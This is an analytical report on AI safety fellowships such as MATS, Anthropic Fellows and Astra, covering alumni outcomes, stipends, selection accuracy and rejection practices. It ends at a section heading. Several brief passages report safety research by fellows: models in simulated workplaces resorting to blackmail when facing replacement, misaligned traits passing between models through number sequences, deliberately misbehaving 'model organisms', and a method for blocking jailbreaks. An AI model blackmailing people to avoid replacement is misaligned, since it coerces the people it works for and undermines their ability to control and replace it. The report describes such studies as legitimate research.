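MATS's most detailed report on outcomes comes from a 2024 survey of people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The table converts the survey's main percentages into numbers of people. The figures in the last column are minimums because they count only alumni known to have had each outcome.

| Outcome | Published figure | Approximate number of people | Minimum share of all 157 alumni |
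|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 35 | 22% |
| Doing independent alignment research | 29% | 21 | 13% |
| Got past a first job interview | 54% | 39 | 25% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 49 | 31% |
| Publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% | 38, if only those who had published answered | 24% |

The first two rows add up to 56 people, or 78% of those who replied. The true share would be 36% if none of the other 85 alumni worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, since people who left the field are less likely to answer, but some busy researchers ignore surveys too.

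MATS reports that 64% accepted a job offer, but this percentage covers only respondents who had got past a first interview and shared the details. There were at most 25 of them, about a third of all respondents. Others may have found work without a formal application, for instance by starting an organization or returning to a doctorate.

The report gives the figure 78% twice, once for the share working on alignment and once for a finding about publications. The second figure is very unlikely to cover all 72 respondents, because only 68% of them had published anything. It most likely covers the 49 who had, which makes 38 people. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so many of these 38 were probably thinking of a post rather than a conference paper.

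"Possibly" and "probably" are also very different answers. Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that a post would never have appeared without MATS could honestly choose "possibly". If 30 of the 38 meant that and the other eight were 80% sure, the expected number of publications due to MATS would be about 12, not 38. MATS also reports that it brought publications forward by one to six months for 14% of alumni and by more than six months for 10%.

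MATS has been open about its mistakes. It first reported that 7% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, then published a correction to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the people it had counted fell outside the survey's scope, and two others had replied too late for the statistics. The correction also gives a figure of 4.1%, which includes the two late replies. The report still has a smaller error, since it describes 16 people as 20% of respondents when they are 22%.

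At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. Their answers may be a better guide to its effect. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with one, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So more than a third expected to do alignment research anyway. MATS could still have made them much better at it, but it probably did not bring most of that group into the field.

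The survey also found that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen would often have found another way into AI safety. But they answered after they knew what MATS had done for them, and free housing and food in Berkeley are worth a lot.

### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

MATS now advertises higher figures. In its call for applications to the ninth cohort, MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. Kidd's appeal uses the same cutoff date but counts co-founders of organizations or teams, not just start-ups. A MATS post about summer 2026 gives no cutoff date, so its "about 80% of alumni" seems to include people who had only just finished.

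The number of people the 80% represents is unclear. The earlier post says they include more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, so if the figures are consistent, there must be roughly 250 or more pre-2025 alumni. Ten percent of 250 is 25 founders. How MATS got the new figure is also unclear, although it said in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked. If the new figure comes from that search, it avoids the survey's problem of people not replying.

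The definition of working on AI safety matters more. MATS reports on 36 fellows who stayed for the 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working on AI safety full time and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The total, 83%, is close to the advertised 80%. But if the percentages cover all 36, only two people worked at technical safety organizations, while 12 did independent research, eight were studying for doctorates and six had no job. Many may have found jobs since. Still, an applicant who reads that 80% work in AI safety probably expects more than two in 36 to have jobs at safety organizations.

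In September 2026 Kidd said that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early October. The closest alternative is *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 and warns that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The related *MATS fellow selection* advises treating that survey as an upper bound.

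### Apollo Research

If a few alumni matter far more than the rest, averages may miss most of what MATS achieves. As an example, MATS most often cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a MATS alumnus who has also been a mentor. According to its entry in the 2024 survey report, Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Hobbhahn says in recruitment posts that it "almost certainly" would not have happened otherwise.

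Hobbhahn is the best source for some of this, because he knows what he planned to do before MATS, when he first thought of starting an organization and whom he met at MATS. If he arrived with no plans to start one and found his co-founders and first supporters through the programme, then Apollo in its present form probably does depend on MATS. A few dated facts of that kind would be stronger evidence than the phrase "almost certainly".

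He is much less able to judge what other people would have done. If he hadn't founded Apollo, its early staff might have joined METR or the UK AI Security Institute, and its funders might have supported another group with similar aims. He might also have founded something like it a year or two later. And Apollo may have needed its first funder or a particular co-founder just as much as it needed MATS. If so, they can't each be given full credit for Apollo, just as the four programmes on Ines's route can't each be given full credit for her career.

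Hobbhahn has stayed close to MATS, and MATS chose to publish his remark about Apollo, so some caution is reasonable. But MATS also published a more cautious answer beside it, from Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organization started by alumni. Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, and that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Hobbhahn's claim is somewhat more credible because MATS evidently didn't publish only the answers that gave it full credit.

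A funder who thinks Apollo alone is worth more than the $6.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave the first four cohorts doesn't need the survey if they also believe that MATS was decisive and that nobody else would have done comparable work. The first belief seems likely to be true, but the second is much less certain because several organizations now test models for dangerous behaviour.

### The worry about a mass movement

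In 2023 some people in AI safety worried that the field's programmes were recruiting too many people too quickly. MATS responded to three versions of this worry.

The first was that there weren't enough jobs. MATS replied that alumni create jobs as well as fill them, and gave Apollo, the start-up Leap Labs and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as examples. It also counted alumni who return to universities or industry as successes if they do more relevant work or gain skills for later. That is a sensible way to judge any individual, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, since almost anyone who leaves MATS without a safety job is gaining some skill.

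The second worry was that MATS trains people who end up making AI more capable. MATS answered that most of its fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have worked in AI regardless. It also made itself less attractive to people without a real interest in safety by paying less than industry internships and requiring background knowledge equivalent to an introductory AI safety course. It estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers.

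This estimate depends on the typical capabilities researcher doing fairly unimportant work, such as image generation. A former fellow with good references from Anthropic or OpenAI is more likely to join a team building the most advanced models, and could do much more harm than the typical one. MATS also now says that applicants need no previous experience in AI safety, which removes one of the barriers to entry.

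The third worry was that fellows would adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. MATS tells fellows to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them, and some have changed mentors when their interests diverged. It also houses people from different streams together, and points out that fellows spend far more time with each other than with mentors. This time seems to matter, since 82% of respondents to the 2024 survey rated peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part, compared with 72% for mentorship.

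### What participants criticize

Most participants are very positive, and MATS reports an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for a recent cohort. But one fellow in winter 2023–24 complained that in the final few weeks their remote mentor met them only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and gave almost no help with the project. More than half of that cohort wanted fewer of the weekly discussions about AI strategy, which could take half a day including the reading, and MATS decided to make them optional.

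Some alumni in the 2024 survey reported downsides for their careers. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another had damaged their relationship with a doctoral supervisor by taking time away for unrelated work. A third found the experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether this was useful to learn.

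Another criticism is that some fellows don't understand the problem they are supposed to work on. Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs the Berkeley campus where MATS held its winter 2023–24 programme, has said that by the end of a cohort half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A participant in 2023 and 2025 thought this was partly true, although most of the people they met were very concerned about the risk, and suggested asking applicants to explain the basic arguments without using the internet or a language model.

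Defenders of the current approach reply that mentors choose their own fellows, and most now want people who can run experiments. A good engineer can build useful tools for alignment research without having a firm view on extinction. Engineering skill is a reasonable basis for choosing someone for a ten-week project, but a mentor who wants the project finished has little reason to care what the fellow does afterwards. Once the fellowship ends, nobody assigns the fellow a safety project, and a company that wants help making its models more capable may well offer the highest salary.

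## The Anthropic Fellows Program and the Astra Fellowship

MATS is independent of AI companies, though many of its mentors work for them. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, supervised by its researchers, and later hires many of the fellows. The Astra Fellowship falls somewhere between the two. Constellation, a non-profit, brings Astra's fellows to its research centre in Berkeley, where they work with mentors from several organizations that might later hire them.

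### From a small pilot to 200 fellows

Anthropic announced its programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and thought newcomers had sped up the company's safety work. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical people who didn't know how to move into AI safety. Fellows would work full time for six months without becoming employees, and Anthropic wanted each of them to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

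The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part, according to Anthropic. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Many projects involve "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave so they can study how it happens. Others cover interpretability, AI control, security and the possible welfare of AI systems.

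For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered American fellows $3,850 a week. Fellows could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, but they needed the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic didn't sponsor visas for them.

OpenAI started a similar pilot in September 2026. It promised fellows a stipend, OpenAI mentors and space in Constellation's building, and expected each to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares these programmes with MATS, using the autumn rates in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

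| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic researchers |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly; no amount in the announcement | API credits and other support | OpenAI researchers |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month for technical fellows | Several organizations |
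| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $8,000 a month | Several organizations |

At these rates, an Anthropic fellow costs about $127,000 over four months, of which $67,000 is the stipend and the rest is computing. An Astra fellow doing technical research costs up to $117,000 over five months. Neither figure includes the mentor's time.

### How many fellows join Anthropic

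In December 2025, Anthropic announced on Twitter that 40% of its first cohort of fellows had joined the company full time and 80% had published their work as papers, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). If the cohort was as large as Anthropic had planned, 40% was only four to six people.

In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic instead says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Some people turn down offers, so the share who joined may be lower. By autumn 2026 Anthropic said that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined to work full time on AI safety. All three statements could be true, but anyone who quotes "40%" should say which one they mean.

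The latest figure is the most useful because it covers far more people. If 150 of the 200 fellows have finished, which is a guess, more than 50 have joined Anthropic. A first cohort of 15 would hardly affect an average over 150 people, so fellows in later cohorts must have joined Anthropic at a similar rate.

Fifty is a lot compared with McAleese's 2025 estimate of 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together. Either Anthropic's safety teams have since grown very fast, with fellows supplying much of the growth, or Anthropic defines safety work more broadly than he did, and probably both are true.

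Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows get safety jobs at other organizations, but it doesn't say how many or where. So up to 65% of past fellows could be at METR, in a doctoral programme or back in their old jobs.

The share of fellows with published research has fallen too, from 80% of the first cohort to just over 65% of all fellows. This may be partly because fellows who started in July 2026 have hardly had time to write anything. Even the first cohort fell short of Anthropic's original aim of a paper from every fellow.

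### The fellowship as a work trial

An Anthropic fellowship gives the company almost 700 hours of a person's work to judge, compared with a few hours in a job interview, which a good candidate has practised for. The mentor sees whether the fellow checks a result that looks too good, how she takes criticism, and what she does in a week when nothing works. Anthropic is open about using the programme to assess potential hires. It promises nobody a job, but says that doing well may show that a fellow would fit in at the company. It still has the fellow's research if it decides not to hire her.

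The fellow is also trying out the employer. She learns whether she likes the work and her colleagues before committing to either, and, like Ines, she leaves with a reference.

Fellows learn less about the host company's systems than one might expect. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and the public interfaces available to any customer, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems. They benefit mostly from what their mentors tell them, such as which problems the company considers urgent or which promising ideas somebody has already tried without success. Little of this appears in papers, and it could save a newcomer months of work.

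The trial can count against her if Anthropic doesn't offer her a job. Other employers know that Anthropic hires more than a third of its fellows, so they may wonder why it didn't hire her. There may have been no opening in her subject, or she may have wanted to work elsewhere, but she will have to explain that, and a strong reference would help a great deal.

### Astra's range of employers

Astra is also a work trial, but with more possible employers nearby. Technical fellows meet weekly with a senior mentor and a research manager, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The host organization pitches projects at the start, and the fellow and mentor choose one. Astra also has a strategy and governance stream, in which people with several years' experience can work on a neglected problem without a mentor. Constellation helps fellows look for jobs or start organizations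 and, unlike Anthropic, helps them with visas.

Constellation tells applicants to its Astra Fellowship that many fellows should end up at participating organizations, and some have. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, then took a job at Redwood, where he now leads a team. He is also an Astra mentor. Michael Chen worked with METR as a fellow and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Fellows whose mentors have no job to offer can meet other employers at Constellation, which has more than 300 visitors a week.

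Astra can also lead to work that no existing employer would have assigned. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, through the fellowship. The scenario they started writing there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. It lists their employers as including three AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), Redwood, METR, and the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the US. It doesn't give the size of the cohort or the number of people at each employer, so the three companies could have hired a tenth of the fellows or more than half. The cohort took part in the winter of 2023–24, so its record is a poor guide to the prospects of someone who finishes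 in February 2027.

Astra is less independent of the companies than it appears. Of the 11 technical mentors Constellation lists, three work at OpenAI or Anthropic and take part through their companies' fellowships. Constellation also manages applications for Anthropic's programme and hosts its Berkeley fellows. Constellation says the same team supports Astra's fellows and those of both companies.

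Five of the remaining eight technical mentors work at Redwood, and 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors work at Coefficient Giving. A fellow mentored there may be as reluctant to criticize a grantmaker as an Anthropic fellow is to criticize Anthropic, especially if she hopes to start an organization that will need a grant.

### What the companies add

The best argument for company fellowships is that companies pay for training and research that charities would otherwise have to fund. At the 2026 rates, 200 Anthropic fellows would cost about $25 million, as much as Coefficient Giving grants Kairos each year. The actual total is uncertain because earlier cohorts had different terms, but it is large for this field.

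The companies also add mentors, though probably fewer than they list. Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's potential mentors, was already supervising MATS fellows in 2023. If he now takes an Anthropic fellow instead of a MATS fellow, the field gains no mentoring. But some of his colleagues might never have supervised anyone if Anthropic hadn't set up a programme that gave them a reason to.

Much of the fellows' research is public and useful to people outside Anthropic. In one project, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models shared a base model. This matters to any company that trains one model on another's output. Other fellows released tools that researchers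 elsewhere can use to trace the steps an open model takes towards an answer.

Fellows have also published results that embarrass the companies. One project put 16 models, including Anthropic's, in simulated workplaces where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several companies resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. Anthropic now advertises the project to new applicants, which suggests that it doesn't suppress all unfavorable findings about its products.

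### How they may steer topics and careers

Critics can accept all of this and still worry that fellows avoid some questions. Anthropic's own researchers propose the projects, which must fit the company's overall research priorities. A fellow can easily study how a model deceives its users, but would find it much harder to study whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises or whether governments should stop it from training a larger model. A fellow who hopes for a job offer in month four also has good reason not to suggest such a project, even if nobody at Anthropic would block it.

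Research can also serve the company's commercial interests while reducing risk. One Anthropic fellow found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from only a handful of examples. The method became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic uses when it releases its more dangerous models, which makes those models both safer and easier to release. People who think Anthropic should release them will see no conflict, but someone who wants the company to slow down might prefer that the fellow had worked on something else.

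The programme's effect on careers is easier to see. Anthropic lists wanting to work there full-time as one sign that an applicant is a good fit, so the share of fellows it hires partly reflects whom it admits. But the programme also exposes undecided people to one employer for four months and pays them about twice what Astra does.

Some jobs at AI companies may have little to do with safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort, including reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance". People with those skills can make models more capable as easily as they can make them safer. Anthropic's 35% figure includes only people who joined to work on safety, and Anthropic doesn't say how many others it hired.

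Earlier evidence from other programmes is mildly reassuring. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS but not Anthropic's programme or Astra. About 30, or 4.5%, seem to have gone to leading AI companies without joining a team explicitly devoted to safety. He made the estimate quickly and without a formal definition. The rate could well be higher for a fellowship inside a company that is always hiring engineers.

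A company can also lose interest in safety research more quickly than a group of independent organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, because OpenAI can't have arranged a five-month programme in a few hours. *The New Yorker*'s report is still relevant to anyone choosing between fellowships, because a company may dissolve the safety team that a fellow has trained to join.

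The company programmes probably do more good than harm for technical research, where a sound result is useful to everyone, whoever paid for it. The case is weaker for people who want to test the companies' models independently or write rules for them. They need to be willing to say things the companies won't like, which is harder if they hope to work at one next year.

A funder could make the independent route more attractive to these people by helping Astra match Anthropic's stipend, which would cost about $41,000 more per fellow over five months. This would not change the difference in salaries afterwards, which may matter more to a 30-year-old with a mortgage.

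## How well programmes can choose among applicants

An Anthropic or Astra fellow can cost more than $100,000. Spending that much on a few people makes sense only if a programme can tell which applicants will contribute most or gain most from the help, and these may not be the same people. Someone who has already published two safety papers will probably do good work as a fellow, but she might have done it anyway. A physicist who has never met a safety researcher might gain far more from the same fellowship. Almost all the evidence on selection is about how well people do afterwards, not how much a programme changes them.

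### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Ryan Kidd. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who completed the first stage, and the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage. Kidd didn't say which group the 2022 figure is based on, so the fall may be somewhat smaller than it looks. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

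Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. The table compares these rates with those of other programmes.

| Programme | Applications | Offers or places | Acceptance rate | Do incomplete applications count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | 450 | 342 | 76% | Not stated |
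| Georgia Tech's student courses, 2025–26 | 359 | About 169 | 47% | Not stated |
| MATS, summer 2022 | | | 33% | Not stated |
| MATS, summer 2025 | | | 4.3%, or about 7% | Yes for 4.3%, no for 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | About 5.5% | Yes |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 30 to 35 | 5% to 6% | Not stated |
| Pivotal | | | About 3% | Not stated |
| AI Safety South Africa's fellowship | | 10 | About 1% | Not stated |

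An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is higher than these rates if she applies to several programmes. If five programmes each accept 5% of applicants and decide independently, she has a 23% chance of at least one offer. In practice the decisions are far from independent, as the strongest applicants get several offers and the programmes often reject the same people.

### Why an application reveals so little

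Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that most applications contain little information. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Research taste is particularly hard to spot, because nearly everyone's first research ideas are bad. Interviews are noisy too, since some people interview badly and others happen to have just solved a similar problem.

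Beth Barnes told Chan that she almost had a panic attack during the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp and probably scored below the usual threshold. She later ran the evaluations project that became METR. As a manager, she has found even long work trials hard to interpret, because she wants to know how fast someone will improve. Stories like hers show that selectors make mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens.

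A senior safety researcher, whom Chan quotes anonymously, listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated them again on what they had done since. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings shifted a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a scale where most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

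How bad this is depends on how widely the ratings were spread, which the researcher didn't report. If both sets had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation between them was about 0.58, which would be respectable for one meeting. If both had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation was only about 0.06. The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, already knowing the outcome of many of these careers, so the original impressions were probably less accurate than the reconstructed ones.

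### What Yale and LSE found

Two university effective altruism groups have checked their own admissions decisions. Both were choosing people for introductory discussion programmes, which they called fellowships, so the results are only loosely relevant to research.

Yale's group interviewed between 22 and 40 applicants a round and admitted about 15. The organizers noticed that a few people who had barely got in became extremely active, so they compared interview scores with later involvement for four cohorts from 2019 and 2020. They ranked involvement from dropping out, the lowest, to becoming president of the group, the highest. A correlation of 1 would mean that the interviews had put people in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that they hadn't helped at all. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organizers decided to admit everyone above a low baseline, or promise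 them a place later.

Each cohort was too small to prove much. For spring 2020, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.66. Combining the four cohorts narrows the interval to roughly −0.4 to 0.3. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely among the people Yale admitted, but a modest one is still possible.

The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) had more success. Besides reading written applications, its organizers watched applicants discuss an article and a couple of other problems in groups of four to six. They rejected about 60%. Applicants' total scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance, mostly because of the group discussion. Scores from the written application for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't help predict performance.

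The two results conflict less than they seem to. When the LSE organizers looked only at involvement with the group, as Yale had, their total score did not predict it either. The score did predict how well people contributed to the fellowship's discussions, which is unsurprising because the interview was itself a discussion. A research programme could likewise test applicants by having them do some research. Neel Nanda's month of training for MATS applicants works this way, but it takes a lot of resources, so he still needs a less demanding way to choose whom to train.

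### How a useful test can look useless

A programme that tests its selection methods only on the people it admitted is likely to underestimate how well those methods work, a problem statisticians call range restriction. For example, height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players because the comparison leaves out nearly all short people, but a team that ignored height when recruiting would choose worse players.

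Suppose that scores on an entrance test have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance among all applicants. The programme admits high scorers, whose scores are much closer together, with a standard deviation only 40% as large as the original. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the fraction of the spread that remains, the correlation among those admitted is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

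In this example, the correlation between test scores and performance among those admitted is 0.20 / √0.79, or about 0.22. A cohort of 15 is too small to distinguish that reliably from zero. The organizers might scrap the test as worthless even though it had been keeping out people who would have struggled.

Range restriction probably explains only part of Yale's result, because in the two spring rounds the group admitted most of the people it interviewed.

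Choosing people on several qualities at once can further distort how much each quality seems to matter. If a programme looks at both coding and research experience, someone who gets in with a poor coding score probably has excellent research experience. Among those admitted, the weak coders may do just as well as the strong ones, even if better coding would help all of them. The formula above doesn't cover this case because it applies only to programmes that select on a single test.

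### The unsigned MATS analysis

*MATS fellow selection*, which is unsigned, gives the largest set of figures on selection for an AI safety programme. MATS describes a similar admissions process on its website but doesn't seem to have confirmed the findings, so they are best treated as suggestive.

One part of the analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, covers a commercial coding test. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to admission. Among the fellows, however, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts).

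The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the analysis doesn't correct for range restriction, and fellows admitted with weak coding scores must have had other strengths. One possible sign of this is that fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Perhaps weak coders got in because of their record in AI safety, or perhaps strong coders care less about safety. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations. MATS still gave applicants to its autumn 2026 empirical track standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill.

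Another part, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, reports that everything measured in an application explains less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its own results for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%.

Even those figures probably overstate how much applications reveal. The statistical model for the two later cohorts appears to use nine features to predict the ratings of 67 and 55 people. In groups that small, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation by chance. After the usual adjustment for this, the three results drop to roughly zero, 24% and 12%. However, mentors' ratings are a poor measure of research ability, and no application could predict such noisy ratings very well. Mentors rated four qualities, but their ratings mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that a mentor who liked a fellow gave high marks for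 everything.

### How many of the best applicants get in

Selection can be very inaccurate and still be worth doing. If MATS filled its 120 places at random from 2,200 applicants, it would admit, on average, about one of the best 22 (the top 1%). Assuming that its judgements and applicants' later performance both follow a bell curve, it would admit about eight of the 22 if the correlation between the two were 0.50, and four or five if it were 0.30.

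Admitting eight of the 22 best people is much better than admitting one, so a programme with so few places should try to choose well. But it would still reject the other 14. Given how much the best researchers may matter, this is a serious loss and a good reason to fund cheaper programmes where some of the 14 can prove themselves. Because selection is so imprecise, the last person admitted is also barely distinguishable from the first one rejected, so near-miss applicants are a promising comparison group for measuring results.

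### Whether prestige attracts the wrong people

A place at MATS has become more valuable on a CV as it has become harder to get. Oliver Habryka, who has watched several cohorts closely, argues that this attracts people who are good at passing selection tests but less committed to safety. Machine-learning jobs at AI companies are among the best paid in the world, and a fellowship that leads to them will draw people who mainly want those jobs. Habryka thinks the median participant has got worse over the last few cohorts.

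Kidd disagreed, saying that mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements had improved. He accepted that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy, but considered this good. He also thought that MATS was admitting more people with strong theoretical ideas than before, although they made up a smaller share of a larger cohort.

Kidd also cited the falling acceptance rate, but it would fall whether the extra applicants were excellent people or careerists. Rising coding scores are also weak evidence if the test is a poor measure of research ability. Mentor ratings are better evidence, but in the unsigned analysis they are flat, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. The flat ratings don't support Kidd's claim, but mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, so the claim could still be true.

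One person who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had slipped slightly. They remembered more people in the earlier cohort who had really impressed them, and also more who were very incompetent. This is one person's memory, but the pattern might be expected when a programme gets better at testing measurable skills. It stops admitting people who can't do the work, along with a few odd applicants who would have turned out to be brilliant. The average fellow could improve while the programme produced fewer exceptional ones.

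MATS has tried to measure commitment directly. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, also part of the unsigned analysis, MATS asked summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference list. But an ambitious applicant can work out what MATS wants to hear, and a sincere one with unusual views loses marks. A year of unpaid safety work would be much harder to fake, but few people can afford it.

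Selecting for commitment also has a drawback even when it works. Someone who responded to Yale's results pointed out that a group that admits only the keenest applicants ends up with people who would have become involved anyway. A programme that wants to change people's careers should therefore leave some room for capable people who are still unsure, and accept that some of them will do something else. The case for demanding commitment is stronger at a fellowship that teaches skills an AI company would pay for.

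### What rejection costs

MATS says the first application form for its summer 2026 programme took one to two hours. At an hour and a half each, 2,200 applicants would have spent 3,300 hours on it, far less than the 48,000 hours that 120 fellows work over ten weeks. But applicants who got further also faced some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, and many people apply to several programmes.

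Some of the effort applicants put in is wasted. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered questions from 13 mentors, got interviews with three of them, and accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that it takes less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, after concluding that time was a significant part of the burden on applicants.

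Discouragement may harm the field more. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a Redwood Research programme rejected them. Nobody knows how many others did the same, because people who leave rarely announce it. But if programmes reject more than half of the best applicants, as they would in the example above, some of those who give up must be people the field badly needed.

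### Rejection letters, referrals and Talent Commons

One applicant who had been rejected several times collected letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all the organizations advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses. A few sent only a couple of sentences.

Other programmes took more trouble over applicants they did not admit. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter. It puts near-miss applicants on a waiting list and encourages overqualified ones to apply as teachers. MATS sent long comments on a work test to someone who had reached the third stage, although a language model wrote much of them. Horizon, which helps people into policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

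A rough ranking is probably the most useful thing a rejection letter could contain, and it takes only one sentence. An applicant who learns she was in the top 10% of those rejected should apply elsewhere immediately, while someone in the bottom half might do better to take a course first. Detailed advice is harder to give honestly, because a programme that can barely predict who will succeed doesn't really know why a particular applicant would have failed.

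Programmes could also refer good applicants to one another. If MATS runs out of places, another fellowship could interview the applicants who narrowly missed out, without screening them from scratch. That fellowship would have to trust MATS's judgement, and the applicants would have to suit its mentors. An application written for an interpretability mentor is also weak evidence of whether someone would be good at policy.

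Kairos is building a more ambitious version called Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Several American field-building organizations are testing it. Kairos hopes that employers and programmes will eventually look there first for candidates, and that it could support a single application form for many research programmes. Candidates will be able to see everything in their profiles, add to it, and leave the database at any time. If most employers come to rely on it, though, candidates may feel unable to leave.

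A single form would save applicants a lot of repetition, but it would also let them apply everywhere with little extra effort. If 2,000 people each applied to ten programmes instead of three, reviewers would have 20,000 applications to read instead of 6,000, and they could no longer treat an application as a sign of real interest. Kairos could avoid this by limiting the number of programmes each person can choose, or by having applicants rank them.

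The greater danger is that shared records would spread mistakes. At present, an applicant whom one programme misjudges gets a fresh start at the next. If the next programme's reviewers can see that MATS scored her poorly, the score will probably influence them even if they try to ignore it, and one bad interview could count against her five times. Talent Commons would do less harm and keep most of its benefits if it shared applicants' work and references but left out other programmes' low scores and rejections.

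## What happens when intake grows faster than mentor capacity

A fellowship's mentor capacity is the number of people its mentors can supervise well at one time. A programme can double its intake in a few months, but mentor capacity grows slowly because a newcomer needs years to become a good mentor. Choosing applicants better would not create more places.

An Astra fellow who reviewed about three years of writing on AI safety hiring estimated in spring 2026 that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. Kairos and Constellation's figure of about 2,000 is at the bottom of that range.

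The Astra fellow also found that many fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, even though acceptance rates below 3% are common. Her data were unpublished, so it is hard to say how many places went unfilled. She thought some governance fellowships might not be finding enough people who met their basic requirements. That may be true, but programmes are poor at predicting who will do well, and some of the people they rejected would probably have made good use of an empty place.

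### What employers told MATS

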